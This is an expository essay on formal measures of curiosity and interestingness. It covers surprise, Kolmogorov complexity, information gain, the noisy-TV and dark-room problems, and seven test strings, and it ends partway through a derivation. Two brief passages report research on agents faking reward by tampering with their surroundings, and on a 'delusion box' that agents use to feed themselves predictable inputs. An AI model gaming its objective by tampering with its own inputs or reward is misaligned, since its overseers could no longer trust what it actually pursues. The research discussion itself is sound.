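# Formal definitions of curiosity and interestingness, and the objects that fool each one

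## What the definitions try to capture, and seven objects to test them on

Interestingness is the quality that makes an object worth a closer look, and curiosity is the drive to take that look. Psychologists have studied both for more than half a century. Researchers who build learning machines also want a formula, because a machine that chooses its own experiments or training data needs a number to choose by. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) describe a self-improving system as a loop in which the system learns from data, generates new data or problems, and then learns from those. A naive version of this loop makes the model worse, which is usually called model collapse. To avoid that, the system needs some way to distinguish what it can still learn, what it already knows, and noise.

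The proposed formulas measure how badly an observer predicts an object, how much the object changes the observer's beliefs, how long a description the object needs, or how fast the observer improves. All of them give sensible answers on ordinary cases, but it is much less clear what they rank highest when someone searches for the object that maximises them. An editor can use a formula to rank forty manuscripts even if it correlates only roughly with taste, because all forty were written by people who hoped for readers. A rough correlation is less reliable when a machine searches all 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits for the top score. Almost none of those strings resembles anything a person ever made, and the one that scores highest may not be one that people find interesting.

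### Superstimuli in gulls and in formulas

Students of animal behaviour met this problem first. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. Around 1950 the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly modified, and compared the pecking. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, recounts that the chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looked quite unlike a gull's head. An object that draws a stronger response than the natural thing the response is for is called a supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus.

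Eggs work the same way. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The gulls responded strongly to shape and size but little to colour and dots, and they tried especially hard to retrieve a big dummy with rounded corners. A biology textbook from Macmillan adds that many birds respond most strongly to the largest round object available, even a soccer ball.

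*Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) explains that an innate response depends on a few "sign stimuli" and not on the rest of the object. A male stickleback attacks a crude model with a red underside far more than a lifelike one without red. A robin attacks a bare tuft of red feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. The effects of several signs can also add up. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and Tinbergen's group found that darkness, fluttering and closeness each raised the number of chases. A pale model that glided past drew few chases, and the experimenters could increase the number equally well by painting it dark or by making it flutter. This is close to a scoring formula with three terms, and an object can score high on it without being a butterfly.

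In a related experiment by Tinbergen, on the colour of the gull's bill patch, the original counts favoured black over red. He later blamed this on having shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated the experiment with and without this imbalance and got results reasonably close to his correction. It is still not known why the rod works. Ross-Smith tested the rod on chicks of the lesser black-backed gull and found some evidence that it matches an inborn taste in food, since the chicks also chose food that was red, thin or striped. She could not rule out that the preference for the rod is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

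The by-product account carries over to formulas best. Natural selection tuned the chick's responses to the few stimuli that chicks actually met, and left its response to everything else to chance. As Ross-Smith notes, such a preference stays hidden until somebody presents the unusual stimulus. Psychologists call a related effect in learning peak shift. When an animal is trained to respond to one colour and not to a neighbouring one, its strongest response often goes to a third colour, further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded one is. If someone adjusts a formula until it separates a set of interesting things from a set of dull ones, the highest score may likewise lie well outside the interesting set.

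A superstimulus of a formal definition is an object that the definition ranks near the top although people judge it dull or worthless. The formula corresponds to the chick's pecking response, and human judgement to the food. The analogy is imperfect because a rod plainly contains no food, whereas people can change their minds about what is dull, and an odd object at the top of a ranking might turn out to be a discovery. So each candidate needs an argument that people would still find it dull after a fair look.

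### Interestingness and curiosity

Interestingness is a score given to an object. In some definitions the score depends on the object alone, so a given string has the same score for everybody. In others it also depends on an observer, meaning the agent or model that predicts, learns or compresses. Herrmann and Schmidhuber take this relational view, in which the score depends on the object's structure and the observer's current state.

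Curiosity belongs to agents and selects what they look at next. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that the word has a broad meaning. They concentrate on specific curiosity, which George Loewenstein described in 1994 as "the desire for a particular piece of information". The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had earlier distinguished exploring to learn something specific from exploring to relieve boredom, which he called diversive. A reader who wants to know why there is a dark stain on the wall in chapter two has specific curiosity, while someone flicking through channels has the diversive kind.

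Ady and colleagues use a bookshop to show how curiosity behaves over time. A reader buys a novel, finishes it within the week and goes straight back to the shop. She has lost interest in that novel because she knows how it ends, but she is as curious as before, and the shop now attracts her more. A formula that only scores objects can describe her loss of interest in the novel, but explaining her return to the shop requires a theory of curiosity as a drive.

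The two also differ in timing. An agent has to choose what to look at before seeing it, whereas most formulas for interestingness only yield a number after the observer has learned. Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard this as the main defect of the existing measures and argue for a forecast instead. They note that in everyday speech, people often call a thing interesting because they feel there is more to learn about it. A curious machine therefore needs a measure of interestingness and a way to predict it, and either can go wrong.

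### Surprise, entropy and what learning can remove

Nearly all the formulas use a few ideas from information theory, the simplest of which is surprise. If an observer assigns probability *p* to an event and it happens, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. Heads on a fair coin has 1 bit of surprise, ten heads in a row have 10, and an event the observer was certain of has none.

Entropy is the average surprise of a source, for an observer who knows the source's true probabilities *P*:

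$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x)$$

*Algorithmic Information Theory (Interestingness Part 1)* (2025), a blog post on the mathematics behind these measures, gives the example of a source that emits one of four strings, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and their average, weighted by probability, is 1.75 bits.

Entropy also limits lossless compression, which shortens data so that a decoder can restore it exactly. Four strings need two bits each if every label has the same length. The labels 0, 10, 110 and 111 reduce the average to 1.75 bits, and the decoder knows where each label stops because none is the beginning of another. Claude Shannon proved that no code of this type can average less than the entropy, and that some code comes within one bit of it. Good prediction and good compression are therefore nearly the same skill, and definitions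 of interestingness use the two interchangeably.

Now let the observer be wrong about the source. Suppose she thinks the four strings equally likely. Each then surprises her by 2 bits, which is 0.25 more than the entropy. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities *P* and her beliefs *Q*:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also measures how much an observation changes someone's beliefs, if *P* is the beliefs afterward and *Q* the beliefs before. If a detective narrows eight equally likely suspects to two equally likely ones, the change is 2 bits.

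Average surprise is the sum of the source's entropy and the divergence caused by the observer's ignorance. Take a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A newcomer who assumes it is fair averages 1 bit of surprise per toss. Once she has learned the bias, her average falls to about 0.47 bits and stays there. The 0.53 bits that learning removed are called epistemic uncertainty, and the remaining 0.47, which learning cannot remove, are called aleatoric. A formula that adds the two parts will lead an agent to keep watching a source of random images, which is known as the noisy TV problem.

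### The shortest program

Entropy describes a source, so it has no value for a single string, such as the text of *Middlemarch*, until somebody supplies probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), needs no probabilities. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and halts. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K(x) because "print 0 a million times" is a short program.

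The value depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. As *Algorithmic Information Theory (Interestingness Part 1)* explains, if a program is very short in C++, you can write a C++ interpreter in Python and put the program after it. The interpreter adds a fixed number of bits, however long x is. That addition is tolerable for strings of a million bits, but for strings of fifty bits it can be much larger than the rest of the value.

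Most strings have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Among million-bit strings, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. A long run of coin tosses therefore almost certainly has a K(x) close to its own length. For strings drawn from a source, the average K(x) is at least the source's entropy, and exceeds it by no more than about the length of a program that describes the source.

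No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could, and that it were ten thousand bits long. Then a program of, say, eleven thousand bits could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists, by the counting argument above. But an eleven-thousand-bit program has printed it, so the string's complexity is at most eleven thousand bits, which is a contradiction. The same proof works for a longer starting program if we replace the million with a large enough number.

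We can still find upper bounds on K(x). A short program that prints x proves that K(x) is small, and every file compressor finds such programs in a limited way. Proving that K(x) is large is harder. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any fixed, sound system of mathematical proof, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. In practice, people use substitutes for K(x), such as the size of a compressed file or time-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use time-bounded complexity, which is computable in principle. Substitutes can be far from K(x). For example, an ordinary file compressor finds no pattern in the digits of pi, although a few lines of code print them.

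### The seven test objects

Each of the seven objects below is about a million bits long. The book is there because people find books interesting. The other six are candidate superstimuli.

| Object | How to make it | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Blank tape | Write a million zeros | Complete order |
| Noise source | Toss a fair coin a million times, afresh at every look | Unpredictability without end |
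| Random table | Toss a fair coin a million times, once, and keep the record | Arbitrary detail that an observer can memorise |
| Digits of pi | Compute the first million binary digits of pi | A short rule behind random-looking output |
| Encrypted blank | Encipher a million zeros with an unknown 128-bit key | A short rule that an observer cannot find |
| Hash chain | Apply the function SHA-256 over and over, and record every billionth output until there are 4,000 | A short, public rule that takes long to run |
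| Book | Take a text of about 125 kilobytes | Ordinary human interest |

The noise source and the random table are indistinguishable on a first look, but only the table repeats exactly on a second. An observer with a good memory can learn the whole table, but the million facts it contains are useless.

The digits of pi pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, though nobody has proved that they always will. An observer who spots the rule can predict every digit. The encrypted blank also has a short description: the cipher, the key and the instruction to encipher zeros. (The cipher has to mix a running counter into each block, or every block of zeros would come out the same and the pattern would show.) Anyone with the key can quickly check that the message is empty. Without it, the best general method is to try the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion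 keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

Everything needed to compute the hash chain is public, including the starting value. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Each step needs the result of the step before, and nobody knows a short cut, so a thousand computers produce the chain no faster than one. Four thousand outputs at a billion steps each make four trillion steps. At ten million steps a second, a round figure for a single processor, that takes about four and a half days, and the resulting string looks like coin tosses. The absence of a short cut, like the security of the cipher, is well tested but not proven.

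These three objects show the difference between looking random and being random. *Algorithmic Information Theory (Interestingness Part 1)* argues that the classical measures handle such cases badly, since a pseudo-random generator should intuitively count as highly random but has a low K(x) because its program is short.

The book is about twenty thousand words long, and we assume it is good and in a language the observer reads. Compression software typically reduces English prose to between a quarter and two fifths of its original size, so the book falls between the blank tape, which is orderly, and the random table, which is incompressible. Many worthless strings compress by a similar amount.

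### Five intuitions about interest

To call any of these objects dull is to lean on some view of what interest is. Five intuitions do most of the work.

- Blank things and random things are both dull.
- Interest fades once a thing is understood.
- Arbitrary detail counts for little, however much of it there is.
- How interesting a thing is depends on what one already knows.
- Some subjects matter more than others.

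The 128-bit key illustrates the fourth. It is sixteen bytes of gibberish to nearly everyone, but somebody who has spent years on the encrypted blank can use it to explain a million bits at once. Herrmann and Schmidhuber formalize this by joining each new object to the observer's store of compressed experience and asking how much shorter a description of the two together could become.

These are intuitions to test, not axioms, and when one conflicts with a formula, we may have to give up the intuition. People watch campfires and surf for hours. They replay songs they know by heart, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that interest fades with understanding. Baseball fans seem to enjoy collecting arbitrary details. Pi is also a difficult case because it fascinates mathematicians, but hardly any of that fascination comes from reading digits 500,001 to 1,000,000.

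The intuition that some subjects matter more than others is the hardest for any formula of this family to capture. Entropy depends only on probabilities, and K(x) depends only on program length. A book on treating malaria and a book on the rules of an invented card game can have exactly the same entropy and K(x), and a definition built only from those quantities must then give them the same score.

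## Surprise and prediction error

The simplest way to make an agent curious is to reward it in proportion to its prediction error. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991 so that an agent would seek out the parts of its world it understood least. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) treats many later methods as variants of this reward that differ only in how they measure the error.

### Four ways to measure the error

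Surprise, −log₂ *p*, requires an observer who states probabilities. Many learning systems produce only a single guess, such as a predicted image x̂. The usual score is then the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², which adds up the squared differences over all pixels. If we read the guess as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width σ, the squared error is surprise in other units:

$$-\ln p(x) = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

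Even so, the two scores can give different rankings. A pixel that shows one of 256 shades of grey at random has 8 bits of surprise, and the best single guess, a middle grey, has an average squared error of about 5,461. A pixel that flips at random between black and white has only 1 bit of surprise, but its average squared error is about 16,256. An agent that seeks squared error therefore prefers the black-and-white pixel, while one that seeks surprise prefers the grey one.

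*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Deepak Pathak and colleagues, 2017) measures the error in a learned feature space instead. A network φ turns each image into a short list of numbers, the agent predicts that list, and the reward is the prediction's squared error. Anything φ leaves out cannot add to the reward.

The last definition in this family counts visits instead of making predictions. The agent's reward for visiting a state *s* is 1/√*N*(*s*), where *N*(*s*) is the number of times it has visited *s*, including the current visit. The reward is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth.

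### Why seeking surprise works in a deterministic world

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent motivated by surprise alone. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, needs a teacher to define its rewards. Orseau wanted an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world optimally.

His agent holds many hypotheses ν about how the world works and gives each a weight *w*. It predicts the next observation *e* with their weighted average:

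$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e)$$

There are two versions. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that turned these agents into working software, defines their utilities, given everything the agent has seen so far, as

$$u_{\text{Square}}(e) = -\xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(e) = -\log \xi(e)$$

The Shannon agent's utility is surprise, so its expected utility is the entropy of its own prediction. The Square agent is named for the squares in its expected utility, −Σ ξ(*e*)². If the next observation is certain, the Square agent's expected utility is −1 and the Shannon agent's is 0. If it is a fair coin toss, they are −1/2 and 1 bit. Both utilities increase as the observation becomes less likely, but the Square agent's cannot exceed 0, while the Shannon agent's has no upper limit.

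Neither formula has a term for knowledge, but both agents seek knowledge in a deterministic world. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that ξ(*e*) mixes the agent's uncertainty, in the weights *w*, with the world's noise, in the probabilities ν(*e*). In a deterministic world, every hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 0 or 1. An observation can then surprise the agent only if some of its hypotheses predicted something else, and the observation refutes those hypotheses.

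Suppose the agent knows it is in one of eight equally likely mazes. A corridor that looks the same in all eight gives it no surprise. A junction that has a wall in four mazes and an opening in the other four gives 1 bit of surprise, and whatever the agent finds there rules out four mazes. A junction where two mazes differ from the other six gives 0.81 bits on average. Other things being equal, the agent goes to the evenly split junction first. After 3 bits it knows which maze it is in, and nothing in the maze can surprise it.

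The total is limited in the general case too. Suppose the agent considers every computable hypothesis ν and gives each the weight 2^−K(ν), so that simpler ones count for more. The true hypothesis μ assigned probability 1 to everything that has happened, so the weighted mixture assigned those events a probability of at least 2^−K(μ). The agent's total surprise over its whole life, however long that is, therefore cannot exceed K(μ) bits. If a 5,000-bit program generates the world, the agent gets at most 5,000 bits of surprise. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite Orseau's theorem that the Shannon agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, meaning that the value of its behaviour converges to the best achievable value.

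In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau gave an intuitive reason to trust knowledge-seeking agents. An agent can fake a reward by tampering with its surroundings, but it gains no new knowledge this way because it already knows what it put there. This argument fails for an agent that measures knowledge by surprise if the agent can toss a coin, because it does not know how the coin will land.

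No computer can run the ideal agent, and any predictor that a computer can run can be surprised forever by a deterministic sequence. A short program can generate this sequence by running a copy of the predictor, checking which bit it assigns the higher probability, and printing the other one. Each digit then surprises the predictor by at least 1 bit. Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that no program can compute the ideal agent's probabilities. A limited agent may be surprised forever even by a sequence that wasn't designed to fool it. If it never learns the rule behind the binary digits of pi, each new digit surprises it by 1 bit.

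### A frame of noise

Suppose the maze also contains a television tuned to static. The agent's camera takes 64 by 64 pixel pictures, and each pixel has one of 256 shades, or 8 bits. A frame of pure noise therefore has 64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768 bits of surprise. The agent can learn that every frame is equally likely, but that does not help it predict the next one, which will be just as surprising.

In a corridor the agent has learned well, by contrast, it might give the correct next view a probability of 0.999. Each step then carries about 0.0014 bits of surprise, so a single noise frame carries as much as some 23 million steps. Solving the eight-maze puzzle yields only 3 bits in total. A Shannon agent that reaches the television therefore has no reason to leave it. The Square agent also stays, because its utility there is so close to its upper limit of 0 that no discovery could improve on it.

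For an observer who knows the true probabilities, no source of such frames has a higher average surprise than noise. People would still find noise dull after a fair look, because nothing they learn from one frame of static helps with the next frame or with anything else. The formula therefore violates the intuitions that random things are dull and that arbitrary detail matters little.

Aslanides tested this in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 tiles, usually running the agents for 200 steps and averaging over 50 runs. In one maze, a tile next to the starting point emitted random observations. The Square and Shannon agents both stopped exploring and watched the tile. A third agent, which seeks information gain, explored normally. Orseau et al. designed this agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*.

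Another of his experiments had no deliberate trap. The maze contained a dispenser that gave out a reward three times in four, and the agents started with the whole map except for the dispenser's position. The two surprise-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because it was the only unpredictable thing left. They explored about 66% of the maze on average, against 77% for the information-seeking agent, though single runs varied widely. In a version where the agents had to learn about every tile separately, the Square agent reached 87%, the Shannon agent 73% and the information-seeking agent 99%. Aslanides attributes the Shannon agent's poor result to its unlimited utility, because the planning program must be given the highest possible utility in advance.

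The dispenser was also the only source of reward, so both surprise-seeking agents collected more reward than an agent that was trying to maximise it, by a margin that Aslanides could not explain. Their reward totals alone would have made the formulas look excellent.

### Predicting only what the agent can control

Pathak and colleagues designed their learned features, φ, to solve this problem. They trained φ on a side task, in which a network uses the features of two successive images to predict what the agent did in between. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help with that prediction, so the task doesn't train φ to record them. In a test using the video game Doom, they replaced 40% of the picture with white noise. The agent with learned features still found its goal, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

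The repair fails if the agent can operate the source of noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. Noise was not a problem in the games, so to test a case where it should be, they put a television on the wall of a three-dimensional maze with a reward at the end. They gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, both with Pathak and colleagues' features and with those of a random network, but some agents learned to reach the goal consistently if they trained for long enough.

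The side task did not help because, to guess that the agent has just changed the channel, the network must detect that the picture is different. This means φ has to give different pictures different codes. The agent cannot predict the next picture's code, so the television again produces a reward. Bhaskara and Wang also expect feature-based methods to get stuck on noise, although they did not test one.

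The repair can also remove too much, because an agent that ignores everything outside its control will miss most of what people have found interesting. Nobody can influence the moons of Jupiter, so an agent of this type would have no reason to follow them. A reader's only influence on a book is to turn the page. The page number is enough to infer that she has turned it, so φ need not encode the words, and the agent would then find a novel no more interesting than a book of random letters.

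### Counting visits

Counting also fails on noise, even though its reward goes to zero for anything familiar, whether or not the agent can predict it. There are 2^32,768 possible frames of noise, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. *N* is therefore 1 for every frame, and the agent gets the full reward each time.

Even an object with no randomness can be a superstimulus for counting. A digital clock that shows the date and the time to the second never repeats a display. An agent that seeks prediction errors would lose interest in the clock within minutes, but an agent that counts how often it has seen each frame would find every second as novel as the first.

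To avoid this, a designer has to decide which frames count as the same. One option is to count visits to each place, so that the television's reward falls to 0.01 after ten thousand visits, like that of any other spot in the maze. Bhaskara and Wang compared such choices on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts just inside the noisy half, moves for 35,000 steps and trains a model to predict the patterns. It is scored on the model's final average error in the left half, where perfect prediction is possible.

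| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Share of late steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Count of visits to each cell | 5.59 | 59% |
| Soft count of pixel patterns | 6.84 | 1% |
| Soft count of cell coordinates | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 43% |

The soft counts come from random network distillation, a method in which one network learns to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. It imitates poorly on unfamiliar inputs and improves with repetition, so its error works much like a count. Both rows of the table use this same method. It narrowly beats a random walk when given the cell's coordinates, but leads the agent into the noise when given the pixels. With prediction error, the model ends up no better than an untrained one.

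Time wasted on noisy cells cannot fully explain the exact count's poor result, as Bhaskara and Wang suggest it does. The random walker spent even more of its late steps on those cells and learned far more. As they admit, random walking was also helped by the open grid, whose learnable half starts nearby. It would do much worse in a real maze. Their remedy is to subtract an estimate of the error that no training can remove, which is close to rewarding learning progress.

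Counting places is not a general solution either. If someone reads a different book in the same armchair every evening, the thousandth book counts as stale when only the location is counted. But if pages that differ by even one letter are counted separately, practically every page of random letters is new. The designer therefore needs to know which differences matter, which is a large part of what a definition of interestingness was supposed to supply.

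### The dark room

If seeking surprise leads to static, perhaps an agent should avoid surprise. This is close to the free-energy principle, Karl Friston's theory of the brain, according to which organisms perceive and act so as to keep their surprise low. An organism cannot compute its surprise directly, so it is supposed to minimise an upper limit on it, the free energy:

$$F = -\log p(o) + D\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid o)\big)$$

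Here *o* is what the organism senses, *p* is its model of the world, and *q* is its current guess about what causes its sensations. The divergence is never negative, so *F* is never below the surprise. Better perception reduces the divergence, and action can reduce the surprise by changing what the organism senses.

The obvious objection is that such a creature should find a dark, silent room and stay there. It goes as follows.

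1. Organisms act so as to minimise their long-run surprise.
2. Hardly anything that happens in a dark, empty room is surprising.
3. Organisms can usually find such a place and stay in it.
4. So organisms should spend their lives in dark rooms.
5. They do not, and therefore the theory is false.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark (2012) replied in *Free-energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. They argue that the room is surprising. Surprise depends on the organism's model, and an animal's model reflects the life its kind leads. Animals expect to eat, move about and meet changing scenes, so they leave the room because hours of darkness and hunger are very improbable under their model.

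This reply accounts well for bodily needs. A healthy animal does not expect the sensations of starvation, so the room eventually becomes surprising, even if it isn't at first. The reply does not apply to a machine with a reliable power supply or a well-fed prisoner.

Expecting variety also doesn't guarantee exploration. An animal might expect darkness in only 1% of its hours and spread the other 99% evenly over a thousand different scenes. An hour of darkness then has 6.6 bits of surprise, while an hour of any one scene, with a probability of about 0.001, has about 10 bits. The animal therefore minimizes its surprise by sitting in the dark, even though it expects a varied life, because darkness is more probable than any one scene.

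Average surprise is the sum of entropy and divergence. An agent that minimises the sum also reduces entropy, so it picks the most likely outcome and repeats it. If it minimised only the divergence, it would spend 1% of its time in the dark and the rest among the scenes. For an agent that minimises the sum to leave the dark, its model has to make staying there improbable, by predicting that an hour of darkness will give way to something else. Friston's reply needs this kind of prior, about how a life unfolds over time.

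But then the behaviour that minimises surprise depends almost entirely on the prior. For any utility function *u* over the ways a life could go, we can build a prior in which the probability of each life is proportional to 2^*u*. The surprise of a life is then a constant minus its utility, so minimising surprise is the same as maximising *u*. This works for an explorer's utility function as well as a hermit's. So even if animals minimise surprise, we can't tell whether they are curious until someone specifies what they expect.

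A defender can answer that in biology this is an empirical matter. Evolution and physiology constrain what an animal expects, and researchers can measure some of it without watching the animal explore. That seems fair, and it means that the dark room does not refute the free-energy principle. But these expectations would also have to be stubborn. An ordinary learner that spends a month in a dark room comes to expect darkness, and after that it has no reason to leave. An expectation that survives any amount of contrary evidence and drives the animal to make it come true works like a desire. For anyone who wants a definition of interestingness, the reply has moved the problem into the choice of prior. (Friston and others later added an explicit term for information gain, which changes the theory's account of curiosity.)

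An artificial agent may also be able to build its own dark room. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares four kinds of agent in a world with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control its own inputs. The agent that seeks correct predictions can use the box to feed itself the same input forever, so that its predictions are always correct. Ring and Orseau find that the box undermines this agent and the ones that seek rewards and goals, while the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as expected.

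### The test objects under both signs

To score the seven objects, we assume an observer that has a perfect memory, looks for ordinary patterns, and predicts prose about as well as compression software does. It does not know the rules behind pi, the cipher or the hash chain.

| Object | Surprise on the first look (bits) | Surprise on each later look (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank tape | about 20 | about 0 |
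| Noise source | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Random table | 1,000,000 | about 0 |
| Digits of pi | about 1,000,000 | about 0 |
| Encrypted blank | about 1,000,000 | about 0 |
| Hash chain | about 1,000,000 | about 0 |
| Book | 250,000 to 400,000 | about 0 |

The blank tape produces a few bits of surprise because the observer needs some time to become confident that the next symbol will be zero. If it starts undecided and gives the next zero a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after seeing *n* zeros, its total surprise over the tape's million zeros is log₂ 1,000,001, or about 20 bits.

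An agent that seeks surprise ranks the book sixth out of seven on a first look. Five objects that people find dull score at least two and a half times higher, and only the blank tape scores lower. On later looks, the noise source scores highest. The other objects lose their appeal once the agent has memorised them. This fits the intuition that interest fades with understanding, but the appeal fades in the same way whether the agent has understood a plot or memorised a million coin tosses.

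Knowing the rules lowers some of the scores. For an observer who recognises pi, or who has the key to the encrypted blank, the million bits shrink to a few thousand at most. Knowing the rule behind the hash chain doesn't help an observer who must make predictions before the computation finishes.

For an agent that avoids surprise, each number in the table gets a minus sign, so the blank tape comes first and the noise source last. The book moves up to second place on a first look, but only because it is more predictable than random bits, and a book that repeated one sentence for twenty thousand words would rank well above it. After the first look, everything except the noise source scores the same. Unlike seeking surprise, avoiding it is consistent with people replaying songs they know by heart, but it also makes a memorised random table exactly as attractive as a favourite song.

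## Information gain

An agent that seeks surprise keeps watching the television because its reward includes surprise that learning cannot remove. One remedy is to reward only the part of each observation that changes the agent's beliefs.

### Measuring a change of beliefs

Suppose an observer gives each hypothesis ν about the world a probability *w*(ν). She then sees *e* and updates to *w*(ν | *e*). Her information gain is the divergence between the new beliefs and the old:

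$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = D\big(w(\cdot\mid e)\,\|\,w\big) = \sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trace this quantity to Dennis Lindley's work of 1956 and give its other name, Bayesian surprise, with a reference to Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi. The name is confusing, because information gain and surprise can be very far apart. Bayes' rule turns the definition into a subtraction, which shows how they differ:

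$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = -\log_2 \xi(e)\;-\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\,\big(-\log_2 \nu(e)\big)$$

The first term is the surprise of *e* under the observer's overall prediction ξ. The second is the surprise *e* would still have caused under the hypotheses she believes after seeing it. If *e* is a frame of static and every hypothesis gives every frame the same probability, both terms are 32,768 bits and the gain is zero. In a deterministic world, the hypotheses that remain possible after *e* gave it a probability of 1, so the second term is zero and the gain equals the surprise. This is why the Shannon agent seeks knowledge in such a world.

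An agent has to choose before it looks, so it needs the expected gain. This is the mutual information between hypothesis and observation:

$$\sum_e \xi(e)\,\mathrm{IG}(e) = H(\xi) - \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,H(\nu) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,D(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

Expected information gain is the observer's present uncertainty about *e* minus the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if she knew which hypothesis is true.

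Some definitions use the fall in the entropy of the observer's beliefs instead of the divergence. The two measures agree on average but can differ in individual cases. Suppose a detective is 90% sure that the butler is guilty and gives the cook the other 10%, and then a new witness makes her think the two are equally likely. Her entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so by that measure she has lost about half a bit of information. The divergence is 0.74 bits, which is a more sensible score for such a discovery.

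### An agent that seeks information

Orseau et al. built their Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent (KL-KSA) on this formula. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total expected gain up to some horizon, so it will walk down a familiar corridor to reach an informative junction. It works with any countable set of hypotheses, but Orseau et al. concentrate on the set of all computable environments, including random ones, and give more weight to simpler environments.

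The KL-KSA has been proved not to count noise as information, and to learn to predict the results of actions it does not take. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an ordinary Bayesian agent is only certain to learn the value of its own policy. It is like someone who drives to work by the same road every day, who learns a lot about that road but may stay wrong forever about the other one. The KL-KSA expects to gain information from a road on which its plausible hypotheses disagree, so it has a reason to try that road. Once no plan offers any expected gain, its remaining hypotheses agree about all the roads within its horizon.

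Information gain also helps agents with other goals. Leike and Hutter describe Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent that seeks reward but switches to seeking information whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. With suitable settings, its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable environment, including random ones.

Strong results support information gain as a way to learn how an environment works. Whether it also measures interest is a separate question, and the noise source and the random table lead to different answers.

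### A million tosses and a million facts

Take a coin of unknown bias θ, and suppose that the observer considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Heads and tails are then equally probable on the first toss, so her uncertainty is 1 bit. If she knew θ, her uncertainty would be smaller, by an amount that depends on θ. Its average is

$$\int_0^1 \big(-\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)\big)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72$$

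The expected gain from the first toss is the difference, about 0.28 bits.

From *n* tosses, she can learn about θ only through the number of heads. Under her prior, each number from 0 to *n* is equally likely, so her uncertainty about it is log₂(*n* + 1), or 19.93 bits for a million tosses. If she knew θ, the number of heads would follow a bell curve with variance *n*θ(1 − θ), whose entropy is about ½ log₂(2π*e* · *n*θ(1 − θ)). For a million tosses, this entropy averaged over θ is 10.57 bits. The expected gain from a million tosses is therefore 19.93 − 10.57 = 9.36 bits.

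The same steps give an expected gain of about ½ log₂ *n* − 0.60 bits for any large number of tosses *n*. For a thousand tosses, this is 4.4 bits. Each doubling of *n* adds half a bit, so a second million tosses adds only half a bit. If the coin turns out to be fair, like the noise source, the first million tosses yield about 8.9 bits, which corresponds to knowing the bias to within about a thousandth.

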